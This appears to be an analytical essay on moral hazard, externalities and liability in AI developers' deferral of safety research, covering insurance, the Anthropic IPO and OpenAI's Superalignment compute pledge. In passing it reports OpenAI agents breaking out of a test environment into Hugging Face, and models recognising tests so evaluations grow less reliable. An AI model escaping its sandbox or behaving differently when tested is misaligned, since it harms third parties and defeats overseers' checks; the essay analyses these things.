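The best form of partial cover depends on what care achieves. Parra and Winter explain that a deductible is best if care makes accidents less likely but doesn't affect their size. If care only makes accidents smaller, the insurer should cover small losses in full and leave the customer with part of the large ones. Much AI safety work reduces the size of accidents rather than their likelihood, such as preparing to shut down a system that has started to misbehave. A developer would then need a stake in the largest losses,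 but limited liability caps that stake, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a huge disaster than for one just large enough to ruin it.

Real insurance does not always follow the theory. American doctors had nearly complete cover for malpractice claims when Danzon (1985) studied them in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*. She argued that even careful doctors want cover because courts make mistakes about what counts as negligence. Making doctors pay part of each claim would also give their insurers less reason to defend them in court. Full cover therefore does not necessarily mean that the customer is careless or that the insurer has overlooked moral hazard.

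### Deferral when others bear part of the loss

The insurance formula also applies to safety research. In the earlier example, waiting for better tools saved 75, and research that came too late cost 10,000. Let p again be the extra chance of being late, and let s be the share of the loss that falls on the developer. The developer gains by deferring if

75 > s × p × 10,000.

Society as a whole gains only if

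75 > p × 10,000.

If the developer bears 1 percent of the loss, it will defer as long as the extra chance of being late is below 75 percent. Society's limit is still the 0.75 percent from the earlier example. These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates of any company's position.

| Share of the loss that the developer bears | Highest extra chance of being late that it will accept |
|---|---|
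| 100% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 75% |
| Less than 0.75% | Any |

If the chance of a loss is 5 percent, a developer that bears 1 percent of the loss saves 75 by deferring and expects to lose only 5, so it defers. Everyone else expects to lose 495. Society is 425 worse off on average, even though the developer estimated everything correctly.

If the chance of being late is below 0.75 percent, the developer would defer the research even if it bore the whole loss. If the chance is above 75 percent, it would do the research now even though it bears only a small share. Shifting the loss to others changes the decision only between these limits. So a critic who has shown that others would bear most of the loss still has to show that the chance of being late is high enough to matter.

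The example assumes that the developer keeps everything it saves. If competition forces it to pass half the saving on to customers and it bears half the loss, its limit is 0.75 percent, the same as society's. A developer is tempted to defer too much when its share of the loss is smaller than its share of the saving, so the temptation is strong if a few shareholders receive the savings and everyone bears the losses.

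The developer may also bear a different share of each kind of loss, which affects whether it would stop if the research came late. In the previous section, stopping to wait caused a loss of 200 and continuing to build caused a loss of 10,000. Suppose the developer bears all of the 200, because its customers go to a rival while it waits, but only 1 percent of the 10,000. It then loses 200 by stopping and 100 by continuing, so it continues. A promise to stop if the tools fail is therefore weakest when the developer bears the loss from delay and other people bear the loss from disaster.

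### Externality and adverse selection

Whether this example is strict moral hazard depends on what people other than the developer can see. If they can see how much care the developer takes and can have that care enforced, the rest of the loss is simply an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from externalities by asking whether the parties have a contract. An insurer has one with its customer, but a factory that pollutes a river normally has none with the town downstream. They admit that this distinction is hard to maintain, because law and social norms can also count as a contract between all members of a society. In that case, every externality comes from a gap in that contract.

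On the narrow view, an AI developer is like the factory because it has no contract with most of the people it could harm. But the choice of remedy depends more on whether care is hidden than on whether there is a written contract. If a meter on the factory's pipe records every discharge, the government can set a limit or charge for each litre. If nobody can trace the discharge, a limit does little good, and the government has to improve its inspections or make the factory bear more of the damage.

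Externalities can cause harm even when everyone knows how dangerous a system is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society. Suppose a safe launch is worth 100 to the developer, and a failure costs the developer 100 and everyone else 1,000.

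| Chance that the launch is safe | Average result for the developer | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | −620 |
| 80% | 60 | −140 |
| 95% | 90 | 40 |

In this example, safety work that raises the chance of a safe launch from 40 to 80 percent makes things worse, because the developer now launches. Raising it to 95 percent would make the launch good for everyone. The developer hides nothing, so better inspections alone would not help. Guest and colleagues recommend giving regulators the power to block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept.

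Adverse selection also involves hidden information, but *Moral Hazard* (1999), a textbook chapter on game theory, distinguishes the two by timing. In adverse selection, one side already knows something about itself that the other doesn't when they sign an agreement. In moral hazard, both sides know the same things when they sign, and one of them then does something the other cannot see.

Suppose that half of all AI laboratories have well-run safety teams and each cause average losses of 200 a year, while the rest each cause 800. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge 500. If the well-run laboratories find this too expensive and leave, the premium rises to 800. No laboratory has become less careful, so the insurer does not need a deductible to restore lost care, though offering a choice of policies might help it tell the two kinds apart.

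Hidden differences between customers can also reduce moral hazard. Parra and Winter show that a customer may take more care if a clean record will persuade insurers that he is one of the safer ones and so lower his future premiums. A developer might likewise take care to protect its reputation. But this incentive works only if the careful party can earn the reward on a later contract, so it gives little protection against an accident that nobody survives.

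### Risk compensation, overoptimism and procrastination

A skier who buys a helmet and then takes steeper slopes is compensating for risk. The helmet makes any given slope safer, and she gives up some of that safety for more excitement. This need not involve moral hazard, because she would do it even if nobody else paid for her injuries. She may end up in more danger overall and still prefer the result.

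AI developers can also respond to real safeguards by taking more risk. If a new monitor halves the danger of each hour that an AI agent works, and the company then uses agents for three times as many hours, the total danger rises by half. Whether that is a bad choice depends on what the extra work is worth and who bears the extra danger. But a promised safeguard has not made anything safer yet, so a company that takes more risk now because it expects better tools in 2028 has no reduction in danger to offset the added risk.

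Honest overoptimism can lead a developer to the same decision as bearing only a small share of the loss. Suppose that the true extra chance of being late is 5 percent, but the developer believes it is 0.5 percent. Even if it would bear the whole loss, it expects to lose only 50 by deferring, so it defers to save 75. A more accurate estimate would change this decision, but more liability would not, because the developer already bears the whole loss.

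The two problems often have to be solved together. If the same developer bore only 1 percent of the loss, correcting its estimate would raise its own expected loss from 0.5 to 5, still far below 75. Raising its share to 100 percent without correcting the estimate would raise its expected loss to 50, which is also too low. The developer would do the research on time only if both changed.

Moral hazard and overoptimism may be hard to separate in practice. People who profit from an optimistic estimate have less reason to question it, so bearing only a small share of the loss can encourage wishful thinking. One sign of moral hazard is that a company is more careful about risks whose losses it would bear than about equally uncertain risks whose losses would fall on others. If the company is also too optimistic about its own sales and construction dates, overoptimism is a more likely explanation.

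Procrastinators know what is at stake and may bear all the consequences themselves, but they give too much weight to today's effort. Suppose doing the research now takes 100 units of effort. Deferring it takes only 25, but raises the chance of being late by 1 percentage point, which adds an average loss equivalent to 100 units. Waiting therefore totals 125, so the research should start now. A procrastinator who counts any later burden at only 70 percent treats the 125 as 87.5 and waits.

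If asked a month earlier, he would have chosen to start on time, because both burdens would still have been in the future. So he would welcome a deadline he could not escape. A party that defers because others bear the loss would not welcome one, since it prefers to defer no matter when it is asked.

| Cause of too much deferral | What would help |
|---|---|
| Moral hazard in the strict sense | A larger share of the loss, or letting others see the care |
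| Externality with visible care | A rule, a charge, or full liability |
| Overoptimism | A better estimate of the chance of being late |
| Procrastination | A binding deadline |

Adverse selection and risk compensation are missing from this table because neither is, by itself, a reason for deferring too much.

### The argument over climate engineering

A very similar worry arises about climate engineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. Many people fear that the prospect of such a remedy will weaken the effort to cut emissions now. Researchers in the field have argued for years about whether "moral hazard" is the right name for this worry.

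The law professor Albert Lin (2013) took this worry, usually called moral hazard, seriously. He was concerned with how governments and the public would respond to the idea of a technical solution, including the psychology of feeling protected. The philosopher Benjamin Hale (2012) objected that the phrase combines several complaints. Each needs its own argument, since one person may mean that people will use resources inefficiently, another that they are avoiding their responsibilities, and a third that relying on technology shows bad character.

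Jesse Reynolds (2015) thought insurance was a poor comparison and risk compensation a closer one. He also argued that doing less of one thing because another has become available is not in itself a mistake. If climate engineering reduced the harm from warming, the best amount of emission cuts might be smaller. Jebari and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the term "moral hazard" with "risk-response feedback", which leaves open whether the prospect of one response makes people do less or more about the others.

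Reynolds is right about substitutes, and the deferral test contains the same idea, because a party that bears the whole loss will sometimes wait. But this leaves open whether the people deciding bear the loss. Those who burn fuel today may get the savings, while people born later face the heat and any side effects of the remedy. Strictly, this is an externality, since people who don't exist yet can't make an agreement with anyone. The neutral term that Jebari and colleagues suggest is useful for describing how behaviour changes, but it leaves out who bears the loss when the promised remedy fails.

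Definitions also differ in the philosophical literature. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* quotes Hale, who defines moral hazard as an insured person becoming more exposed to risk, and Baker, who defines it as insurance weakening the incentive to prevent losses or limit their cost. The article treats the two definitions as similar enough for its purposes, but the difference matters for deferral. Hale's definition could cover the skier with the helmet if "insurance" is read loosely, while Baker's requires somebody or something to cover the loss.

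Some work on AI uses the term even more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues call it "a form of moral hazard" that the most vulnerable are not always those best placed to reduce the danger.

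Moral hazard does not follow just because the people most vulnerable to a risk are not the ones best able to reduce it. Aeroplane passengers are more vulnerable than the engineers who design the plane and can do much less to make it safe. But if inspectors can check the engineers' work and the manufacturer pays for every crash, the passengers' vulnerability gives the manufacturer no incentive to neglect safety. Saeri and colleagues identify where moral hazard could arise, but showing that it does would also require knowing how much of the loss the responsible party bears and how well others can check how careful it is.

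### Some harder cases

A researcher might put off a paper because she expects an AI system to do the coding in a tenth of the time next year. If she has other useful work and the result is not urgent, this is good planning. If she keeps meaning to start and never does, it is procrastination. If her grant pays out whatever she does, and the funder cannot tell waiting from idleness, the delay may be moral hazard between her and the funder. The wider public may also lose something if the paper comes late, which would be an externality because most of the benefit of her research goes to other people.

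A laboratory that is liable for all the damage it might cause, and has the money to pay, may still postpone safety work because it is certain that better tools will arrive. If the liability is real, the cause is overoptimism rather than moral hazard. But liability law gives a company little reason to prevent damage greater than its assets, and none if no court would survive to enforce it. Most laboratories that look fully liable for a catastrophe would therefore not be, so overconfidence may not fully explain why they postpone the work.

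**A laboratory has liability insurance.** This case is closest to the original meaning of moral hazard. When liability insurance first appeared, people resisted it because it might weaken the law's power to discourage harm, as Shavell explains in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. Suppose the laboratory is liable for the full 10,000 and its policy pays 9,000. The laboratory bears the other 10 percent, so it will accept up to a 7.5 percent extra chance of being late instead of 0.75 percent.

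That result depends on the insurer not noticing the deferral. If the insurer can see it and adds the extra expected payment to the premium, the laboratory pays for nine-tenths of the added risk through the premium and one-tenth through the deductible, so its limit returns to 0.75 percent. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, therefore treats insurers who know how their customers behave separately from those who don't. An insurer that inspects laboratories might even see more than the government does.

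Liability insurance also involves victims, who are not parties to the contract. Parsons argues in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* that this adds kinds of moral hazard that insurance of one's own property generally lacks, including hazards connected with claimants and the legal system. For an AI laboratory, the most important gap in coverage is damage above the policy limit. The insurer has no reason to charge for that damage, so even an insurer that sees everything the laboratory does will not make the laboratory bear that part of the cost.

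When a laboratory builds AI systems on schedule but postpones the safety work, the delay may be public, since companies announce both their products and their plans for automated alignment. If outsiders also knew exactly what work was missing and how dangerous its absence was, and the law could require the work, the delay would be an externality that the government had failed to correct.

Outsiders see only part of a developer's safety work. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. But most risk management was still voluntary, and tests before deployment had become less reliable because models more often recognise when someone is testing them. Outsiders can therefore read what a developer has promised, but they cannot judge how thoroughly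 it looked for problems or how likely its research is to be late.

In this case, the loss that falls on others is an externality whether or not anyone can check how much care the developer takes. If the developer takes less care because some of it can't be checked, there is also moral hazard in the strict sense. Better inspection would bring the case closer to a plain externality, which rules could then address, but it would not by itself make the developer bear more of the loss.

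Suppose people hear that AI will solve alignment in time and stop pressing for regulation. They are taking less care, but this is not moral hazard on their part because they would bear the loss themselves. If they believe the promise because it is well supported, they are relying on it sensibly. If it is not well supported, they have what Guest and colleagues call a false sense of security. In that case, it could help to have outside auditors examine how well the safety methods work, and to have a way to reverse a deployment that turns out to be a mistake.

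The developer's behaviour, unlike the public's, is moral hazard if the developer keeps making the promise while quietly cutting the work needed to fulfil it. The developer gains if people stop asking for rules, and it usually knows more than they do about how the research is going, so the public bears the consequences of a decision it cannot see.

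## Who bears the loss if automated alignment fails

How long a developer will put off safety research depends on its share of the possible loss, and that share varies with the harm. A company might pay for nearly all the damage from a stolen database but almost none of the damage from a disaster that killed millions. The rest falls on its customers and insurers, on taxpayers, and on people who had nothing to do with the company.

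### What the company can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the victims of an accident can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' personal property. Once the damages exceed those assets, the company pays no more for a bigger disaster. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects safety.

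Suppose a firm has assets of 500 and builds an AI system that could cause other people a loss of 10,000. Safety research costs 100 now or 25 later. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if the firm does the research now and 25 percent if it waits. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but it can't pay more than the 500 it has. Waiting therefore adds 5 percent of 500, or 25, to the damages it can expect to pay, and saves 75 on the research. The firm gains 50, while everyone else can expect to lose another 475. It would do the research now only if it had more than 1,500 to lose.

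Liability for negligence works better than strict liability here. The firm pays only if it took too little care, so doing the research now removes all of its liability, not just the liability for the extra 5 percentage points of risk. Waiting costs 150, made up of 25 for the research and 25 percent of 500 in expected damages, while acting now costs 100. Assets of a little over 300 would be enough to make the firm act now. But a court has to be able to tell that a careful firm would have done the research, and outsiders often can't. And if the court holds the firm liable only for disasters that the research would have prevented, the advantage over strict liability disappears.

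A firm like this also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost at least 2,000 (20 percent of 10,000), which is four times everything the firm owns. Most of the premium would pay for protecting the victims rather than the firm.

Anthropic is far richer than the firm in this example, but it could also do far more harm. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised about $105 billion more in November by selling shares to the public and to a group of technology companies. The total is roughly $237 billion, before fees and anything it has spent since. This would pay for all of $100 billion in damage, about 24 percent of $1 trillion, or 2.4 percent of $10 trillion.

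Victims might get even less. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment behind it. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually have the same priority as ordinary suppliers. If victims had claims of $1 trillion and suppliers claimed the full $895 billion, each group would get about 12.5 cents on the dollar. Suppliers would probably claim less, since they could rent their chips to someone else. A court could also keep the company running and give the victims shares in it, which might be worth a lot if its customers stayed.

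### Shareholders, founders and staff

At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Shareholders could lose all of this in a disaster even if the victims received only a fraction of it, because most of the value is profit that investors expect the company to make later. So the owners have more at stake than the company could pay in damages, and more reason to be careful than liability law alone gives them.

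The share price matters most for accidents short of a catastrophe. A 10 percent fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders $110 billion, many times more than any fine a regulator could impose on the company today. A developer with a bad safety record could also lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments.

But part of this loss would fall on other developers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose an accident at one of five equal companies costs each of them 20. A precaution that prevents the accident saves the industry 100, but saves the company that pays for it only 20. That company's share of the loss is larger if customers mainly blame whoever caused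 the accident. The companies also have a reason to watch one another, since each can lose from a rival's carelessness.

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its filing to risks, including risks to humanity's survival, but investors did not seem very frightened. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer. Trading opened at $111.50.

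Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic reveals little about how likely they think a catastrophe is. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent gains nothing by selling Anthropic and buying something else, because no investment pays out if everyone is dead. She will pay as much for the shares as someone who puts the chance at zero, provided they agree about all the other outcomes. Investors therefore have a financial reason to mark down a company's shares for risking a lawsuit or a ban, but not for risking extinction.

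Shareholders can also sell before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 23.65 million shares at the offering for nearly $2 billion, or about $280 million each on average. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Most existing holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to a year. The founders still have a great deal to lose, and it is prudent for anyone whose wealth is all in one company to sell some shares. But sellers don't have to return the money if the company needs research in 2029 that it postponed in 2026 and never completed.

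The founders' control of the company does not shrink as they sell shares, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the trust's five trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The trustees would therefore neither profit from haste nor lose money if it went wrong. Public shareholders bear losses but cannot outvote the founders.

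Shareholders are at least warned about the risks they take on. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that AI systems that build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. This is close to the failure that critics of automated alignment fear. An investor who reads the warning can decline to buy, and one who buys anyway will find it harder to claim later that the company misled her. People who never buy a share face the same danger but cannot decline it.

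Companies buy directors-and-officers insurance, which gives executives some protection that shareholders lack by covering claims against managers personally. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could use this coverage to enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. If staff had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives. That would increase the executives' own share of the loss, but it might also make them prefer that staff not put safety problems in writing.

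### Insurers and the companies that use AI

Insurance can make a customer careless, but AI developers have little of it. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says in the same article that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

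Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry. National Law Review quotes the company's warning that some AI liabilities may be impossible to insure on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

For moderate losses, this shortage of insurance gives a developer more reason to take care, because an uninsured company pays for the damage itself. Anthropic used its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement, and OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money for future claims. When losses exceed the company's assets, the public bears the rest, as an insurer would, but without charging a premium or inspecting anything.

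Insurers mostly fear that one fault will produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and its payments will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and it fails for everyone together once in a hundred years. The average payment is still $100 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that a specialist at the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not a failure in a widely used model that affects everyone who relies on it.

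Some insurers are preparing to pass this risk back to customers. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One version removes cover for physical injuries and for harms such as defamation, while another removes cover only for harms such as defamation. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed by insurers across 49 states by mid-2026.

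Insurers have withdrawn less cover so far than these filings suggest. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option for later. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called excluding AI risks a "backward step" and said it would steer clients to other insurers. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers now cover is in policies that don't mention AI. A customer with such a policy may pay the same premium whether it uses AI carefully or recklessly, so this part of the market does resemble the textbook case of moral hazard.

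The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. A hospital or bank might find that neither its insurer nor the developer will pay for a model's mistake, because the developer's contract limits what customers can claim. Bloomberg Law recommends that companies check for such gaps before a loss. It also notes that some special AI policies cover only models the customer has declared in advance, or exclude systems the customer can't explain. A developer whose AI keeps designing its own successors could have trouble meeting either condition.

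Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, so even a small policy can add an outside check on safety. But an insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same for a $50 million accident as for the end of civilisation. It therefore has good reason to look for common, moderately expensive errors and almost none to pay for a long search for rare, enormous ones.

### Governments as fine collectors and as insurers

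Governments can increase a developer's share of the risk by fining it before any disaster happens. The EU's AI Act has the largest of these fines. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the duties on general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, the limit is 7 percent or €35 million.

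Basing the limit on the previous year's turnover makes a large difference for a company growing this fast. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 is limited to 3 percent of that, or about $138 million. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the limit for 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

Penalties under American state laws are much lower. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. The penalties are mostly for violating specific duties, such as the duty to report serious incidents, so they do not rise with the damage. Their main effect may come from the publicity.

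Insurance can weaken even the European fines. The insurer QBE now offers to cover fines under the AI Act for customers that show they comply with the Act's governance rules. QBE may do some of the regulator's work if it checks compliance properly, but otherwise companies are just paying a premium so that a fine would cost them less.

Governments also end up as insurers, whether or not they intend to. They pay for emergency services, and voters expect them to help when a private company can't. Some people in the industry have asked the US government to go further and provide a liability backstop, which would pay claims above a certain amount.

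The effect of such a backstop on safety depends on the level of damages at which the government starts paying. Suppose the judgment-proof firm again has assets of 500, faces a possible loss of 10,000, and saves 75 by postponing the research. Under strict liability, it will accept an increase of up to 15 percentage points in the chance of disaster. If the government pays only the damages above 500, the firm's incentives stay the same, because it could never have paid that part. The victims are much better off, at the taxpayers' expense. If the government starts paying at 100, the firm has only 100 to lose and will accept an increase of up to 75 percentage points. A backstop that starts below what the firm could pay therefore encourages it to take more risk, unless the government charges for the cover or sets conditions.

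### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed another company when they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the test and was responsible for the environment, while Hugging Face had no say in either.

OpenAI bore some of the loss through its two-week training pause and the restrictions that followed, though its researchers moved most of the restricted computing power to other models. It also had to investigate what its agents had done, and its reputation suffered, but none of this compensated Hugging Face.

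To work out OpenAI's share of the loss, we would also need to know what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs, how much business it lost, and how much OpenAI or an insurer reimbursed it. We can't infer these amounts from the length of a training pause, so OpenAI might have borne one-tenth of the total or nine-tenths.

OpenAI was not judgment-proof in this case. It had around $60 billion of investors' money in late 2025, so it could have paid for a breach many times worse. For losses of this size, the company's share depends on whether a court or a settlement makes it pay. Many small losses never reach a court. Suppose a million users each spend an hour changing passwords after a breach, and each would have paid $20 to avoid the chore. Together they have lost $20 million, but hardly any of them will sue for $20. The developer can leave this loss with the public even though it could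 easily afford to pay.

### Losses that no court can award

Courts usually award damages after harm has happened, to someone who can claim them. Extinction would leave no claimant and no court, so it would not matter whether the company or its insurer could pay.

The law can penalize a developer for risking human extinction only by forbidding the risk or charging for it in advance. Suppose a developer launches a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and expects a profit of 100 if it is safe. If the system is safe, nobody has a loss to sue over, and the developer keeps the 100. If it kills everyone, no one is left to collect damages. The developer pays no damages in either case, even though the launch exposed eight billion people to a 10 percent risk of death.

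*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Because the catastrophe has not happened, the court cannot calculate damages by the usual method of adding up the victims' losses.

Damages still matter for the most likely accidents. Bloomberg Law accepts that insurance may become irrelevant after harm on a civilisational scale, but adds that most AI incidents could be severe without being catastrophic. A company that improves its controls to avoid ordinary lawsuits may also make a catastrophe less likely. But the two goals overlap only partly, since better protection against unauthorised payments will not show whether a model would behave well once it was powerful enough to take control.

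### Would developers take care because they would die too?

If an AI company's system killed everyone, the people who run the company would die along with their families, and no profit could make up for that. This is a serious objection to the claim that they have little to lose. It also limits the risks they will accept, since very few executives would launch a system they thought would probably kill them.

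Fear of their own death gives people only a limited reason to avoid a risk, however many others would also die. Suppose an engineer takes a shortcut that raises the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Her own chance of dying rises by one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that an American dies on the road in a year. People accept that risk for the convenience of driving. Across eight billion people, the same increase in risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. She may well avoid the shortcut because she cares about those people, but fear for her own life would give her little reason to.

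The objection is also weaker for disasters that some people survive. If an engineered pandemic kills one person in twenty, a developer's own chance of dying is about one in twenty, and perhaps less if she is rich enough to isolate herself.

Fear of dying can even be a reason to hurry, because people who wait may die of something else first. Binder's rule shows how much this matters. Assume again that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. The highest launch risk worth accepting then depends on whose survival one counts:

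| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Highest launch risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 1% |
| A person with about 60 years left | 1.7% | 14% |
| A person with about 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% |
| A person with about 10 years left | 10% | 50% |

An executive with 40 years left to live who thinks only of his own survival would launch once the risk fell to 20 percent. Someone who wants humanity to survive would wait until it fell to 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the executive waits about 9 years and the other person about 39. The executive would therefore skip about 30 years of safety work, even though he would die in a failed launch.

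Most people care about more than their own survival. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that for anyone who isn't purely selfish, having children is a partial hedge against their own death, but not against extinction. An executive who wants his children to outlive him should therefore find extinction much worse than his own death, and accept less than 20 percent. The paper's title refers to an opposing effect, in which acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. People tend to value the future less when they may not live to see it, and a higher risk of extinction can have the same effect. Since the benefits of safety work come later, someone who expects the world to end soon may see less point in investing in it.

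A good objection to the comparison between 20 percent and 1 percent is that it sets one person's interests against those of humanity over the very long term, including people who may never exist. If only people alive today count, the executive's interest in surviving looks much like everyone else's, because the average person also has about 40 years left. He would choose roughly the launch date that would suit the average person best. On that view, developers' interest in surviving conflicts with the public's much less than the table suggests.

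Wealth might even make developers more cautious than other people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose, while those who are "comparatively satisfied and secure" should prefer to wait. A healthy founder who has already sold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars belongs in the second group.

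Profit, however, is a reason to launch sooner. A developer that waits may lose its lead, its customers and its place in history, while most people lose none of these if a different company launches first. Suppose the executive minds these losses as much as a further 5 percent risk of death each year. Under the same rule, he accepts a launch risk of 43 percent instead of 20 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a founder who is already rich may care much less about further profit. But anyone who feels some of this pressure will accept a higher risk than an otherwise identical person without a stake in the company.

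The table also shows that no single launch date would suit everyone. A launch at 20 percent risk comes too late for the person with 10 years left and too early for the person with 60, who would wait until the risk fell to 14 percent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that fall takes more than three years. An executive may share the average person's interest in survival, but being exposed to the danger himself does not give him permission to choose for billions of people who disagree about when to launch.

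## Delegation from the public to the developer to the AI

Automated alignment involves delegating the same work twice. The public leaves safety research to a developer, and the developer leaves most of it to an AI system. Both times, the principal depends on an agent whose effort is hard to see. But the developer is a company that responds to money, reputation and law, while the AI system has nothing to lose in the ordinary sense, and its training shapes its behavior. The developer can vouch for the research only if it can judge the AI's work.

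### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team is a well-documented case of the first kind of delegation. In July 2023, the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

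Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which it reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between reviews. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

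Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised. One source told Kahn that the company never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total then doubled every year. (These figures are invented.) The pledge could mean any of the following:

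| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company has each year | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the July 2023 amount each year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Almost nothing for three years, then the rest | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

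The first reading does not fit OpenAI's wording, but it was an easy mistake to make, and the South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the announcement. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 percent in its first year and still kept its word by providing the rest by July 2027. Kahn's reporting is therefore better evidence that OpenAI neglected the team than that it broke the literal pledge. Still, if OpenAI had intended to keep the pledge in full, it would have had little reason to repeatedly refuse the team's requests.

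### What outsiders could check

In *Letter to OpenAI*, published by the office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked in 2024 whether the company would honour the pledge. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI could therefore avoid giving a percentage by answering yes. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years.

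Altman then wrote, in a post quoted by NDTV, that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company". This is broader than the original announcement. OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute to aligning superintelligence, so it could fairly count other teams' work on that problem. But it had described work on the safety of current models as separate.

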